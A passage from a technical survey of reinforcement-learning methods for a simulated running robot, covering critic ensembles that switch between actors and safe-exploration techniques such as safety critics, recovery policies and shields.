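M(s′, π(s′)) ≥ Qᵢ(s′, μᵢ(s′))

Now multiply both sides by γ, add the reward for the first step and average over chance. By the Bellman equation, the right-hand side becomes Qᵢ(s, a). Since this holds for every i,

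E[ r + γ M(s′, π(s′)) ] ≥ M(s, a)

The same inequality holds at s′ and at every later state. Each time we apply it, we replace another step of prediction with a reward the switching controller collects, while discounting shrinks the remaining prediction towards zero. The controller's true value is therefore at least M(s, a).

The theorem is stated for a controller that can search every possible action, whereas Huang and colleagues' controller chooses from only ten. The proof still holds because it requires only that each actor's own action be available, and the ten candidates always include those actions.

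The error term matters much more. A controller that relies on scores with errors of up to ε can choose an action 2ε worse than the best one at every decision. With a discount factor of 0.96, the total penalty can reach 50ε. A perfect run is worth 25 units on the scale used earlier, so an error of half a unit makes the guarantee useless. Limiting the penalty to 5 units would require every critic to be accurate to within 0.1 everywhere. Barreto and colleagues note that the penalty is the same when improving on a single policy, so the weakness comes from approximate critics, not from switching between policies.

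Switching can also do much better than the guarantee. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a row, where one policy always moves right and the other always moves left. Each earns at most 2 units of reward before getting stuck at an end. A controller that switches policy at the ends earns a unit at every step, however long the episode lasts. A runner might benefit similarly from switching between an actor that clears obstacles well and one that is fast on open ground.

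### Averaging loses the guarantee

Huang and colleagues average their critics' scores instead of taking the highest, and the theorem does not cover averaging. The following table shows why. Actors 1, 2 and 3 propose actions A, B and C, and the scores are invented but assumed to be exact.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Critic 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Critic 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
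| Mean | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Action A could be a long stride that only actor 1 can complete, B a quick short step that only actor 2 can follow up, and C an ordinary step that suits all three actors. Choosing by the mean selects C, which is worth 6. Executing A and leaving actor 1 in charge is worth 10, as is executing B and leaving actor 2 in charge. Even drawing one actor at random and letting it finish the run would earn 8.7 on average.

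The mean score is the expected return if the controller executes the action and then draws one actor at random to make all later decisions. The controller never does this, but averaging is still reasonable if the actors are about equally good at continuing from any position, because the actors' true values are then nearly the same. In that case the theorem applies to the mean too, with ε as the largest gap between the mean score and any actor's true value.

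Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. In the earlier example of a runner approaching a ball, the safe high step had the higher mean score across three critics. Under the maximum, the stride that dooms the runner wins by 25.6 to 24.4, because one critic badly overrates it. Barreto and colleagues warn that an overestimated Q-value may determine the action. Their remedy is to keep training whichever value function determined the action, which is impossible once the networks are fixed.

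The scores alone cannot show which rule is right. Scores of 10, 0 and 2 for one action may mean that only the first actor can follow it up successfully, or that the first critic is wrong. Even exact critics would disagree wherever their actors differ in skill, so disagreement between separately trained critics is an imperfect measure of uncertainty.

Hussing and colleagues study a third rule, max-following, which executes the action of whichever policy would have the highest value if it kept control from then on. Each critic scores only its own actor's action. In the table, this rule picks A or B. In the ball example, the three actions score 9.1, 21.4 and 20.4 with their own critics, so it picks the high step. With exact values, max-following does at least as well as the best single policy. But if a critic overrates its own actor's action, no other critic checks the score. This error is likely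 because the actor was trained to raise that critic's score.

Small errors can also eliminate the benefit of switching. In another of Hussing and colleagues' examples, max-following with exact values earns almost a full unit of reward per step, but a tiny error in the value estimates at the starting state reduces its return to zero. The best single policy also earns almost nothing in this example, so the controller loses only what it would have gained by switching.

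### Falls at the handover

In the first stage of the 2017 competition, deepsense.ai combined two runners, as the team reports in the collection by Kidziński and colleagues. A careful runner jumped the three obstacles in roughly the first 200 steps. A second runner, which was 20% faster and had trained without obstacles, then took over for the remaining 800. When the team switched instantly, the body was in a state the second runner had not encountered in training, and the runner fell.

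A gradual blend solved the problem. At step k of the transition, the team executed

(1 − k/150) × careful runner's action + (k/150) × fast runner's action

and it needed all 150 steps for a smooth change. That is 1.5 seconds at the simulator's time step. A runner at four metres a second covers six metres in that time, so on the final course, where the later balls were two to four metres apart, it would have met at least one ball in mid-blend. A blend this slow is also no use for avoiding a trip a fifth of a second away.

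The fall after deepsense.ai's switch shows a situation in which critics could also fail, although no critic chose the moment of that switch. A critic trained only on the fast runner's experience would have had little basis for scoring the body's posture when the careful runner handed over control. Abrupt handovers are not always dangerous, however. NNAISENSE, which came second in 2018, changed networks after 100 steps, and its better controller did not fall in the team's tests.

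Huang and colleagues do not report how often control switched between actors or whether falls followed a switch. Their totals show that switching caused at most 7 falls in 100 runs with one critic and at most 4 with ten, compared with 25 falls for a single actor that never handed over control. Their actors all trained on the same task, which probably made their gaits easier to combine than those of one actor trained to jump and another trained to sprint.

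Hussing and colleagues tackle unfamiliar states directly with an algorithm called MaxIteration. It builds the switching controller one time step at a time:

1. Run the controller built so far up to step h.
2. From the states it reaches, let each original policy finish the episode, and fit a value function for that policy to the results.
3. At step h, follow the policy with the highest fitted value, then move on to step h + 1.

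The value estimates now need to be accurate only on average over the states the switching controller visits, whereas Barreto and colleagues' theorem requires a bound everywhere. They must still be very accurate, because doubling the length of an episode cuts the permitted squared error to a sixteenth. The method also takes a lot of computation. A runner with ten actors and 250 decisions would need 2,500 fitted value functions, each based on new simulations.

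Hussing and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version that refits only every few steps. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it always did at least as well as the best original policy, and it sometimes completed a task that none of the original policies could. In other cases the return rose but the arm still failed the task. An arm that pauses between two policies can usually carry on, so these results are weak evidence about whether a runner would keep its balance.

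Another approach is to prepare the first controller for the handover. *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (2023) does this with estimates of the next controller's value at the boundary where control passes to it. For deepsense.ai's runners, this would mean rewarding the jumper for landing in a posture from which the sprinter does well. The paper's argument depends on good behaviour crossing the boundary in one direction only, as when a robot first walks to a box and then pushes it, but an ensemble that can switch back and forth 25 times a second has no such boundary.

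### Training the actors together

The mismatch disappears if the critic learns the value of the switching controller itself. Huang and colleagues tried this by training the actors together with a modified Bellman target:

Q(s, a) = r + γ maxⱼ Q(s′, μⱼ(s′))

The ordinary target assumes that the critic's own actor also chooses the next action. The modified target uses whichever actor's proposal scores highest in the next state, as the controller does at run time. In the table above, A would then be worth 10 no matter which actor proposed it, because the controller would follow actor 1 afterwards. Critics trained towards this target would all estimate the same quantity, so averaging their estimates would make sense again.

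Huang and colleagues found that joint training performed about the same as combining separately trained pairs, but they give no figures. The mismatch may have had little effect on performance. Or joint training may have fixed the mismatch but introduced other problems, since actors and critics that learn together tend to become more alike, and a maximum in the target favours overestimates. We can't distinguish between these explanations from similar performance alone.

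The actor ensemble of Zhang and colleagues, which trains five actors with one critic, uses the same target. They relate it to "options", policies that keep control until a stopping rule ends their turn. If β is the probability that a turn ends at each step, the target for an action in actor i's turn is

r + γ [ (1 − β) Qᵢ(s′, μᵢ(s′)) + β maxⱼ Qⱼ(s′, μⱼ(s′)) ]

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary target, in which actor i keeps control forever, and setting it to 1 gives the joint target, in which every turn lasts one step. On two tasks in which the body can fall, the jointly trained ensemble without tree search had an average return of 1142 against plain DDPG's 815 on a two-legged walker, but 1972 against 2133 on a hopper. Zhang and colleagues did not test separately trained actors, so their results can't show whether the joint target is better.

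Double Bootstrapped DDPG, the 2017 design with several heads on a shared network, removes only part of the mismatch. The whole ensemble chooses actions during training, so the replay buffer includes states that follow a switch between policies. But each critic head's target uses the next action from its own actor head, so the critic estimates an action's value as if that actor would choose every later action.

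### Holding a choice for several steps

A controller could also leave the chosen actor in charge for a while, which would bring its behaviour closer to what that actor's critic predicts. The best evidence for this comes from *QMP* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which uses switching to gather training data. *QMP* trains policies for several tasks at once and lets the current task's critic choose at every step which policy collects the next piece of data. It also tested running each chosen policy for a fixed number of steps. The paper's theory requires a choice at every step, so it no longer applied, but learning improved in some environments, such as a maze where different tasks share parts of their routes. Because the switching served only to gather data, the experiment did not test whether keeping an actor in charge for longer makes a finished controller safer.

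Holding one actor for five decisions is risky for a runner, because the hold lasts a fifth of a second, about as long as some falls take, and the critics cannot reject a dooming action during that time. A safer rule would let the controller switch at any step, but only if another actor's proposal outscored the current actor's by a set margin, with each proposal scored by its own critic. If every score is within ε of its true value, a margin of 2ε ensures that each switch is an improvement, so errors cannot add up from one switch to the next. The margin would also have to be small enough to allow the corrections that prevent falls.

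*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) keeps the choice at every step but changes what the scores predict. The method learns a model of the states each policy will visit, then chains these models to score plans such as "follow policy 1 for a while, then policy 2" without training on the combination. The improvement guarantee still holds if the set of plans is "suffix-closed", meaning that whenever it contains "1, then 2" it also contains "2" alone. Otherwise, the controller could start a plan and be unable to choose the rest of it when the switch was due.

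One experiment used a simulated four-legged ant with four policies, each trained to walk in one direction, and a reward only at a target. Ordinary generalised policy improvement reached the target in about half of the episodes. When the scores also covered plans with one switch between policies, the ant reached it in nearly all of them. If a target lies diagonally ahead, following any single policy may miss it. Every ordinary score is then close to zero, so the ant cannot use the scores to choose a direction.

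A stumbling runner could face the same problem. Suppose one actor can get a foot down in time but then topples, while another could steady the body once the foot is down. Each actor alone would fall, so even exact critics would give the first actor's step a low score, and the controller might reject the only action that could prevent the fall.

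## Critics trained to predict failure, and safe exploration

Huang and colleagues' method does nothing to prevent falls during training. Their runners probably fell thousands of times in simulation, without damage, and the critics learned from those falls which actions to score low. A real four-legged robot would break long before it had learned that way. Safe exploration means limiting failures while a reinforcement learning agent is still learning. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) state this aim as a constraint that the probability of failure in an episode should stay below a chosen limit while the agent collects its data.

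Several safe-exploration methods nevertheless filter actions much as Huang and colleagues' 2017 controller does. Their critics predict failure instead of reward, and the methods add a threshold and a rule for what to do when no action passes it, both of which the 2017 controller lacked.

### A Bellman equation for failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). It trains a safety critic, which estimates the risk of future failure, with a Bellman equation of its own:

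Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

Here I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 if not, a′ is the next action, and γ_safe is the safety critic's discount factor. A failed state scores 1. An action certain to end in failure n steps later scores γ_safeⁿ, and an action that never leads to failure scores 0. If γ_safe were 1, the score would be the probability of ever failing.

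For a runner that earns one unit per decision, this critic gives the same information as a reward critic with the same discount factor. A fall after n decisions gives a risk score of 0.96ⁿ and a return of 25 × (1 − 0.96ⁿ). The two critics differ when speed varies. In the earlier example, a slow but stable runner had a return of 12.5 and a fast runner two seconds from an unavoidable fall had 21.8, so no threshold on return could reject only the fast one. Their risk scores are 0 and 0.13, so any risk threshold between those values rejects only the fast runner.

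The discount factor and the threshold together determine how far ahead the filter can detect failures. By default, SQRL sets the discount factor, γ_safe, to 0.7 and the threshold to 0.1. The filter then rejects an action that is certain to lead to failure six steps later, which scores 0.118, but allows one that is certain to lead to failure seven steps later, which scores 0.082. With decisions 40 milliseconds apart, as in Huang and colleagues' work, the filter would reject only actions that lead to a fall within about a quarter of a second, which is enough for a quick trip but not for a slow loss of balance.

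At every step, SQRL draws k actions from one stochastic actor and discards those whose risk exceeds the threshold. It then picks among the rest at random, favouring those the actor was more likely to propose. If none passes, it executes the one of the k actions with the lowest risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

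In the first phase of training, the agent learns an easier task in a setting where failures are acceptable. In the second, it learns a harder task with the filter on. The safety critic is meant to predict the failures of the filtered controller. If it were trained on all the data, it could rate a cautious action from early in training as dangerous only because the actor, still unskilled, fell soon afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it on recent runs of the filtered controller. However, they compute its targets with next actions from the unfiltered actor, because a new safety critic predicts that most actions will fail, and the filter would reject nearly all of them. As with Huang and colleagues' critics, the score then describes a slightly different controller from the one that acts.

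### Four assumptions and a walking robot

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold, given four assumptions:

1. The safety critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. At any step, an action either cannot cause a failure or causes one with a probability above the threshold.
3. The data from the first phase cover every state and action that occur in the second.
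4. In every state that is not yet a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another such state.

The fourth assumption, that every unfailed state has an action that can lead to another unfailed state, is false for a runner. In the last instant of a fall, the pelvis drops below the limit whatever the muscles do. In a deterministic simulator, a runner that could always reach another unfailed state would never have to fall, so the assumption rules out doomed states and with them the problem that Huang and colleagues set out to solve. The assumption is also too weak for the proof, because the filter would reject an action that fails 99 times in 100, even though such an action satisfies the assumption. The first and third assumptions are unrealistic for a runner too, because trained networks are never exact and the competition's final course put the balls in new positions. Srinivasan and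 colleagues use the assumptions only in the proof, not in their experiments.

One experiment trained a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk first at 0.3 metres a second and then at 0.4. During the second phase, the robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC, which went through the same two phases without a safety critic. SQRL also penalises the actor during training for proposing risky actions, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the filter.

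On a harder task, in which a simulated hand turns a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method. One of the other methods was a version of SAC that combined ten reward critics cautiously. It was the study's closest method to a critic ensemble, but it used the critics for training, not to filter actions. Plain SAC dropped the cube more often than SQRL but turned it better, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe SQRL's policy on this task as overly cautious.

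The threshold controls this caution. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 crossed the bridge, while one with a threshold of 0.05 took the long way round.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

An agent that prefers low risk scores tends to pick actions whose risk the critic underestimates, just as an agent that prefers high Q-values tends to pick overrated ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter this by training their safety critic, Q_C, to overestimate. They minimise the usual squared Bellman error plus an extra term:

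α × (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the actor's current actions)

The extra term raises the estimated risk of actions the actor currently proposes and lowers that of actions already in the replay buffer. These effects largely cancel when the two sets of actions are similar, but if the actor proposes something new, its estimated risk is higher than it would be from the data alone. The technique reverses conservative Q-learning, which lowers reward estimates for unfamiliar actions.

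Before each step, the agent draws an action from its actor and checks the action's risk against a threshold. If the action fails this check, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If none passes, it executes the drawn action with the lowest risk.

Drawing so many candidate actions gives the critic more chances to pass a dangerous one by mistake. If none of the candidates is safe, a mistaken pass makes little difference to Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent, because its fallback would also be one of those candidates. It would matter for a controller with a separate recovery policy, because it would stop that policy from taking over.

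The threshold changes during training:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − share of episodes that failed in the last round)

The constant χ is the failure probability that the designer will accept. With γ at 0.99 and χ at 0.03, two of the paper's settings, the threshold can never exceed 0.0003. If more than 3% of the last round's episodes failed, the threshold is negative, and no action's true failure probability can fall below it. The agent probably spends much of its early training choosing the least risky of its candidates.

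Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new version of the actor. It holds with high probability:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk, and δ limits how far one update may change the actor. ε_C is the largest difference, across all states, between the average risk of the new actor's actions and the old actor's risk in the same state. A larger overestimate tightens the bound, which is the formal reason for making the critic overestimate risk on purpose.

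At the paper's own settings, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. The only value that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee for ε_C is 2, which makes the term 2,800. Only an overestimate of about 28 would cancel it, but they cap the risk scores at 1. The bound becomes useful only if each update changes the risk very little.

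The experiments are better evidence. Across five simulated tasks, the method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. The one locomotion task rewarded a four-legged Laikago robot for walking as fast as possible, and the robot started training with an actor that could already stand. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show its falls only as curves averaged over four training runs, so the 50% is not a figure for walking. An ensemble of 20 safety critics without the deliberate overestimate also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

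Even with χ set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training. They add that a bound on the probability of failure limits failures but does not eliminate them. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

### Critics that ask whether the agent can get back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) judge actions by whether the agent could undo them. They train one policy to attempt the task and another, the reset policy, to return the system to its starting state. The reset policy's critics score each action before the agent executes it. If the score is too low, the reset policy takes over immediately. They call this an early abort, and use it to try to reduce the number of hard resets, in which a person has to put the robot back.

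Because a single critic may misjudge unfamiliar states, they use an ensemble, normally of 20, and compare three ways to read its scores:

- an optimistic agent aborts only if every critic's score is below the threshold
- a realist agent aborts if the mean score is below it
- a pessimistic agent aborts if any score is below it

If the scores are 6, 8 and 13 and the threshold is 10, the pessimistic and realist agents abort and the optimistic agent continues. Eysenbach and colleagues expected optimism to help exploration but cause more hard resets, and pessimism to do the opposite. In a small grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task when the threshold was high. On the continuous tasks, which included a two-legged walker on a cliff, the choice of rule made little difference to the resets or the final reward.

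The size of the ensemble seemed to matter more. On a task in which an arm pushes a puck, an agent with one critic failed to learn and still needed many hard resets. Among agents with several critics, larger ensembles slightly reduced the resets without affecting the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that ensembles help mostly by making predictions in new states less biased, not through the choice of rule. If that carries over to Huang and colleagues' controller, having several critics may matter more there than the choice between mean and minimum.

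Early aborts cut the number of resets a simulated cheetah needed while running along a cliff to about a tenth of the number under ordinary training, and the cheetah also ran better in the end. But its reset reward depended partly on its distance from the starting point, and a competition runner should never return there. The critics for such a runner would need a different target, such as whether it can return to a stable stride. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent cannot learn to avoid a danger before it has encountered that danger or something similar.

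### Policies trained to recover

SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics take their fallback from the same actor that proposed the rejected actions. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate fallback policy. If the risk score of an action proposed by the task policy, which is trained to maximize reward, exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained only to lower the risk score acts instead. The recovery policy and the safety critic first learn from recorded failures, which people can stage under supervision, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle.

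Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to failures during learning. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method on six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, and three times as high on a real surgical robot arm. SQRL, one of the five safe-learning methods they compared, used the same pretrained safety critic, so the advantage over SQRL came from how the agent used the risk scores.

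Skipping the training on recorded failures made the method much worse, but freezing the safety critic and the recovery policy after that training did far less harm. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not escape it. On a task in which an arm lifts one block without toppling others, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than one trained directly on the critic's gradient. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

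A controller also needs a way to predict whether its recovery policy can still help. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to do this for a four-legged robot. They ran the robot's walking policy under random pushes and saved its state at each of the 150 time steps before each fall. They restarted the simulator from each saved state with the recovery policy in control and recorded whether the robot stayed up. The critic learned to predict this outcome, and the recovery policy takes over when the prediction drops below a threshold.

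This label is closer to the definition of a doomed state than SQRL's risk score is, because it does not count every state from which the walking policy would fall as lost. It still depends on one recovery policy, so a better policy might survive some states labelled hopeless. The threshold has to be fairly high, because a controller that waits until the predicted chance of recovery is 20% will fall after four in five handovers if the predictions are right.

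### A guardrail around a frozen policy

Most of these methods change the actor as well as filtering it. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, left the task policy frozen, as Huang and colleagues did with their actors. Two networks estimate the risk of a collision, and the guardrail uses the higher estimate. It has three possible responses:

- If the risk is low, or the robot is not heading for an obstacle, it executes the task policy's action unchanged.
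- If the risk is higher, or the two networks disagree strongly, it searches for a safer action close to the original. It executes the new action only if the estimated risk drops by a set margin, and otherwise keeps the original.
- If the risk is high and the robot is very close to an obstacle and still approaching, a recovery policy takes over.

In the second response, disagreement between critics triggers a search for another action, whereas Kanazawa and colleagues proposed using it to alert an operator.

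The table gives the share of simulated maze runs with at least one collision. Each figure comes from 300 runs.

| Guardrail | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 65.3% |
| Recovery RL | 40.7% | 69.0% |
| Chen and Nan | 29.0% | 41.3% |

The robot reached its goal about as often with Chen and Nan's guardrail as without one. Recovery RL's slightly higher collision rate in the large maze could be chance, but the average number of collisions per run also rose, from 18 to 28. Chen and Nan attribute this to Recovery RL's use of a single threshold to decide when to hand over control. In a separate test in the large maze, small corrections alone reduced the share of runs with a collision to 46%, the recovery policy alone to 51%, and the two together to 40%.

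On a simulated arm that had to reach around an obstacle, the guardrail cut collisions from 70 in 100 runs to none. The arm still reached its goal every time but took 11% more steps.

A runner would be harder to protect than the maze robot, which could touch a wall and carry on. The maze robot's guardrail also received the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, while no comparably simple measurement shows which way to move to avoid a fall. The guardrail also learned from failures. Its training data included deliberate collisions, and its critic and recovery policy kept learning in the simulator after the task policy was frozen.

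Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, argue against adding a filter only at deployment. The filter's corrections, like a switch between actors, can take the robot into states that its actor did not encounter in training. They therefore keep the filter on while a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, so that the actor adapts to the corrections and needs fewer of them. This gives up the main convenience of Huang and colleagues' scheme, which works on actors that are already trained.

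Ju and colleagues' safety critics predict whether the robot will stay up for a set number of steps. As the robot improves, it falls less often, and a critic trained on its recent experience may lose its ability to predict falls. They therefore separately store the steps that led to falls and include some in every update. They combine the critics by averaging only the more pessimistic predictions, a compromise between Eysenbach and colleagues' realist and pessimistic rules. In their tests, predicting further ahead caught more delayed falls but made the critics harder to train and sometimes too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

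### Weighing speed against falls

If standing still carries no risk, a safety critic for a running robot will rate it at least as highly as any stride, so something else has to choose among the actions that pass the safety check. A reward critic can choose alone because its single number covers both speed and falling. However, that number averages over possible outcomes, so it can make a rare fall look worth the risk.

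Suppose a fast stride returns 27 units if it succeeds but has a 5% chance of causing a fall within five decisions, in which case it returns 4.6. Its expected return is 25.9, so an accurate reward critic scores it above a safe stride that returns 25. A runner that took this gamble 20 times in a race would fall in 64% of races. A safety critic with a discount factor of 0.96 would give the stride a risk score of about 0.04, if the runner is otherwise safe. The stride would pass a threshold of 0.1 but not one of 0.03, so the designer must choose how much risk to allow per step.

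*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) keeps the reward critic but makes it sensitive to rare failures. Each of several critics predicts a distribution of returns. The method pools these distributions and trains the actor to maximise the average over the worst outcomes, so an action scores badly even if only some of the critics predict a failure. For the fast stride, half of the worst 10% of outcomes are falls, so the average over that 10% is 15.8, compared with 25 for the safe stride.

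Stachowicz and Levine trained a real one-tenth-scale off-road car this way. It crashed less than half as often during training and ended up more than 10% faster. Some of the improvement may come from another feature of the method, which restricts the car to cautious actions at first and widens the range as the critics become more confident. The method needs no separate risk threshold, but the designer still has to choose what share of outcomes counts as the worst.

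An ensemble like Huang and colleagues' could use both types of critic, with safety critics to reject candidates and reward critics to rank those that remain. Labeling failures would take no extra work, because the simulator already ends a run when the pelvis drops too low, and the steps stored from earlier training would supply the examples. The actors could stay unchanged. The designer would still need a threshold that does not reject every fast stride, and a fallback for when the safety critics reject all ten candidates.

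## Shields that reject actions on the strength of a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, removed the risk threshold by calculating which actions are safe instead of estimating their risk. Their shield sits between the controller and the system it controls. It uses a model to check whether an action could break a written safety rule, now or later. If so, the shield blocks the action and executes a permitted one instead. The designer must supply the model, which has to cover everything the system might do.

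### Computing the safe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues start from a safety specification and an abstract model. The specification defines what must never happen. They write it in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step". The abstract model lists every outcome that each action could have in each of a finite number of simplified states. It can omit details irrelevant to the specification, but it must include every outcome that could really occur.

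One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, one to two litres flow in every second, and up to one litre can flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the controller opens the valve. If nobody draws water, six litres can flow in before the valve may close again, which fills the tank to its limit. Opening the valve was therefore a dooming action, although the tank takes another three seconds to fill. The shield blocks this action whenever the level is above 93 litres. For the same reason, when the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres.

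The algorithm finds such limits by treating control as a game against the environment. At each turn the environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the controller answers with an action. The algorithm starts with all the states that do not break the rule. It deletes every state from which the environment could force the system out of the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Call the remaining set W. The shield then permits

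{ a : every state that could follow action a in state s is in W }

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the calculation takes less than a second. W is a worst-case version of the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure is avoidable. The shield therefore blocks actions that make failure unavoidable by construction, whereas a critic can only give them a low score.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both results depend on the model being right. If the environment does something the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on.

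### Ranked lists

A shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the action that the controller has chosen. Checking the chosen action works with a controller that has finished training, like Huang and colleagues' actors. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the controller submit several actions in order of preference. The shield executes the first one it permits, or a different permitted action if it rejects them all.

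This is the formal method closest to choosing among candidates, because averaging the critics' scores already ranks the candidates. In the earlier example of a runner approaching a ball, one critic overrated the dooming stride and put it first, ahead of the short stride and the high step. A shield with a correct model would reject the dooming stride and execute the short one, so the critic's error would slow the runner but not cause a fall. The difference is greater when every candidate would doom the runner. Huang and colleagues' controller then executes the highest-scoring one, while the shield searches for a safe action outside the candidates.

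In one experiment, a simulated robot had to visit two regions of a grid in order without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. It found the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions to the shield and received no penalty for rejected ones. Part of the benefit may come from faster learning, because the robot could learn about several actions from a single step. In another experiment, a simulated car never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. The car chose among only eight headings, and the shield needed data only on which sides of the car were close to a wall.

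### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield cannot check continuous actions one by one, because there are infinitely many. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare three ways of keeping actions inside a safe set. All three rely on a function that verifies whether an action is safe in a given state. The function may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

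Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, but only those from −0.5 to 0.5 are safe in the current state. The table shows what each method does with an unsafe proposal of 0.8 and a safe one of 0.2.

| Method | Proposal 0.8 | Proposal 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement at random | Any value from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Replacement by a fallback controller | That controller's command, such as 0 | 0.2 |
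| Projection to the nearest safe command | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Masking restricts the controller to safe commands from the start. Here it compresses the whole range from −1 to 1 into the safe half, so it changes even proposals that were already safe. An actor can adapt to this if it trains with the mask, but adding the mask after training would weaken all its movements. Replacement and projection leave safe proposals unchanged and are easier to add to trained actors.

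Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking works only if the safe set is a box with the same centre as the full range of commands. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to other convex shapes. One of its methods, the ray mask, moves each command along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. Another, the distributional mask, cuts off the part of the actor's probability distribution that lies outside the set. In the motor example, the actor would still favour the same commands but could never draw one above 0.5.

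Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They combined each method with each of five learning algorithms and trained every combination ten times. None of the shielded controllers broke a safety rule. On the drone, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking.

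Projection also intervened more often. In tests after training, it changed a TD3 controller's commands on 26% of steps, compared with 12% for random replacement and 5% for a fallback controller. For SAC, the rates were 52% with projection and 5% with random replacement. Each controller had trained with its own shield, so the rates could be quite different for controllers trained without one.

The high rates are consistent with a weakness of projection that Krasowski and colleagues describe. Projection moves an unsafe command to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe commands at the next step, and may leave hardly any after several unsafe proposals in a row. Small rounding errors at the edge can also leave the optimiser without a solution, so the controller still needs a fallback. For these reasons, and because projection is complicated to implement, they advise against it unless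 the designer already has suitable constraints for the system.

Replacing a rejected action with a random one from the safe set would work poorly for a runner, because the 18 muscle signals would be uncoordinated. The critics' next-ranked candidate, if it passed the safety check, would at least be a movement that a trained actor chose for that state.

### The requirement that a safe action always exists

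A shield is of little use in a state where it rejects everything. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield "proper" if it can return a permitted action in every state. This is possible only if the safety rules are realizable:

for every observation o and every memory h, there is an action a that satisfies the rules

The memory h holds recent steps, for rules that depend on them. Realizability requires every state to have a permitted action, which is stricter than requiring that the rules can be satisfied in some state.

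Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that navigates among unknown obstacles using 23 distance readings. One set of rules limits how far the robot can turn or drive when an obstacle is close. With only these rules, the robot tended to rock back and forth in front of obstacles, so a second set forbids repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. Together, the two sets can forbid every available action.

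The shield sorts actions into cells to decide what counts as a repeat. With three cells and a memory of 100 steps, the robot reached a state with no permitted action in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells it never did, but a formal check before deployment showed that such states could still occur. Seeing none in 500 episodes is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6% per episode. The formal check, however, may reject a shield that would work, because it covers every state, including some that a shielded robot could never reach.

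Using rules that had passed the check, the shield cut a well-trained controller's collision rate from 3% of runs to zero. For a controller that received no distance readings, the collision rules alone cut the rate from 78% to zero. With the rules against repetition added, that controller collided in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings and expect more distance sensors to prevent them. A shield for the 2017 runner would have had a similar problem, because it would have had to allow for an unseen second ball anywhere the course rules permitted.

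A finite set of candidates cannot promise a safe action, even where one always exists. With K for the viability kernel, μᵢ for actor i and T(s, a) for the state that follows action a, the promise would be:

for every s in K, there is an actor i for which T(s, μᵢ(s)) is in K

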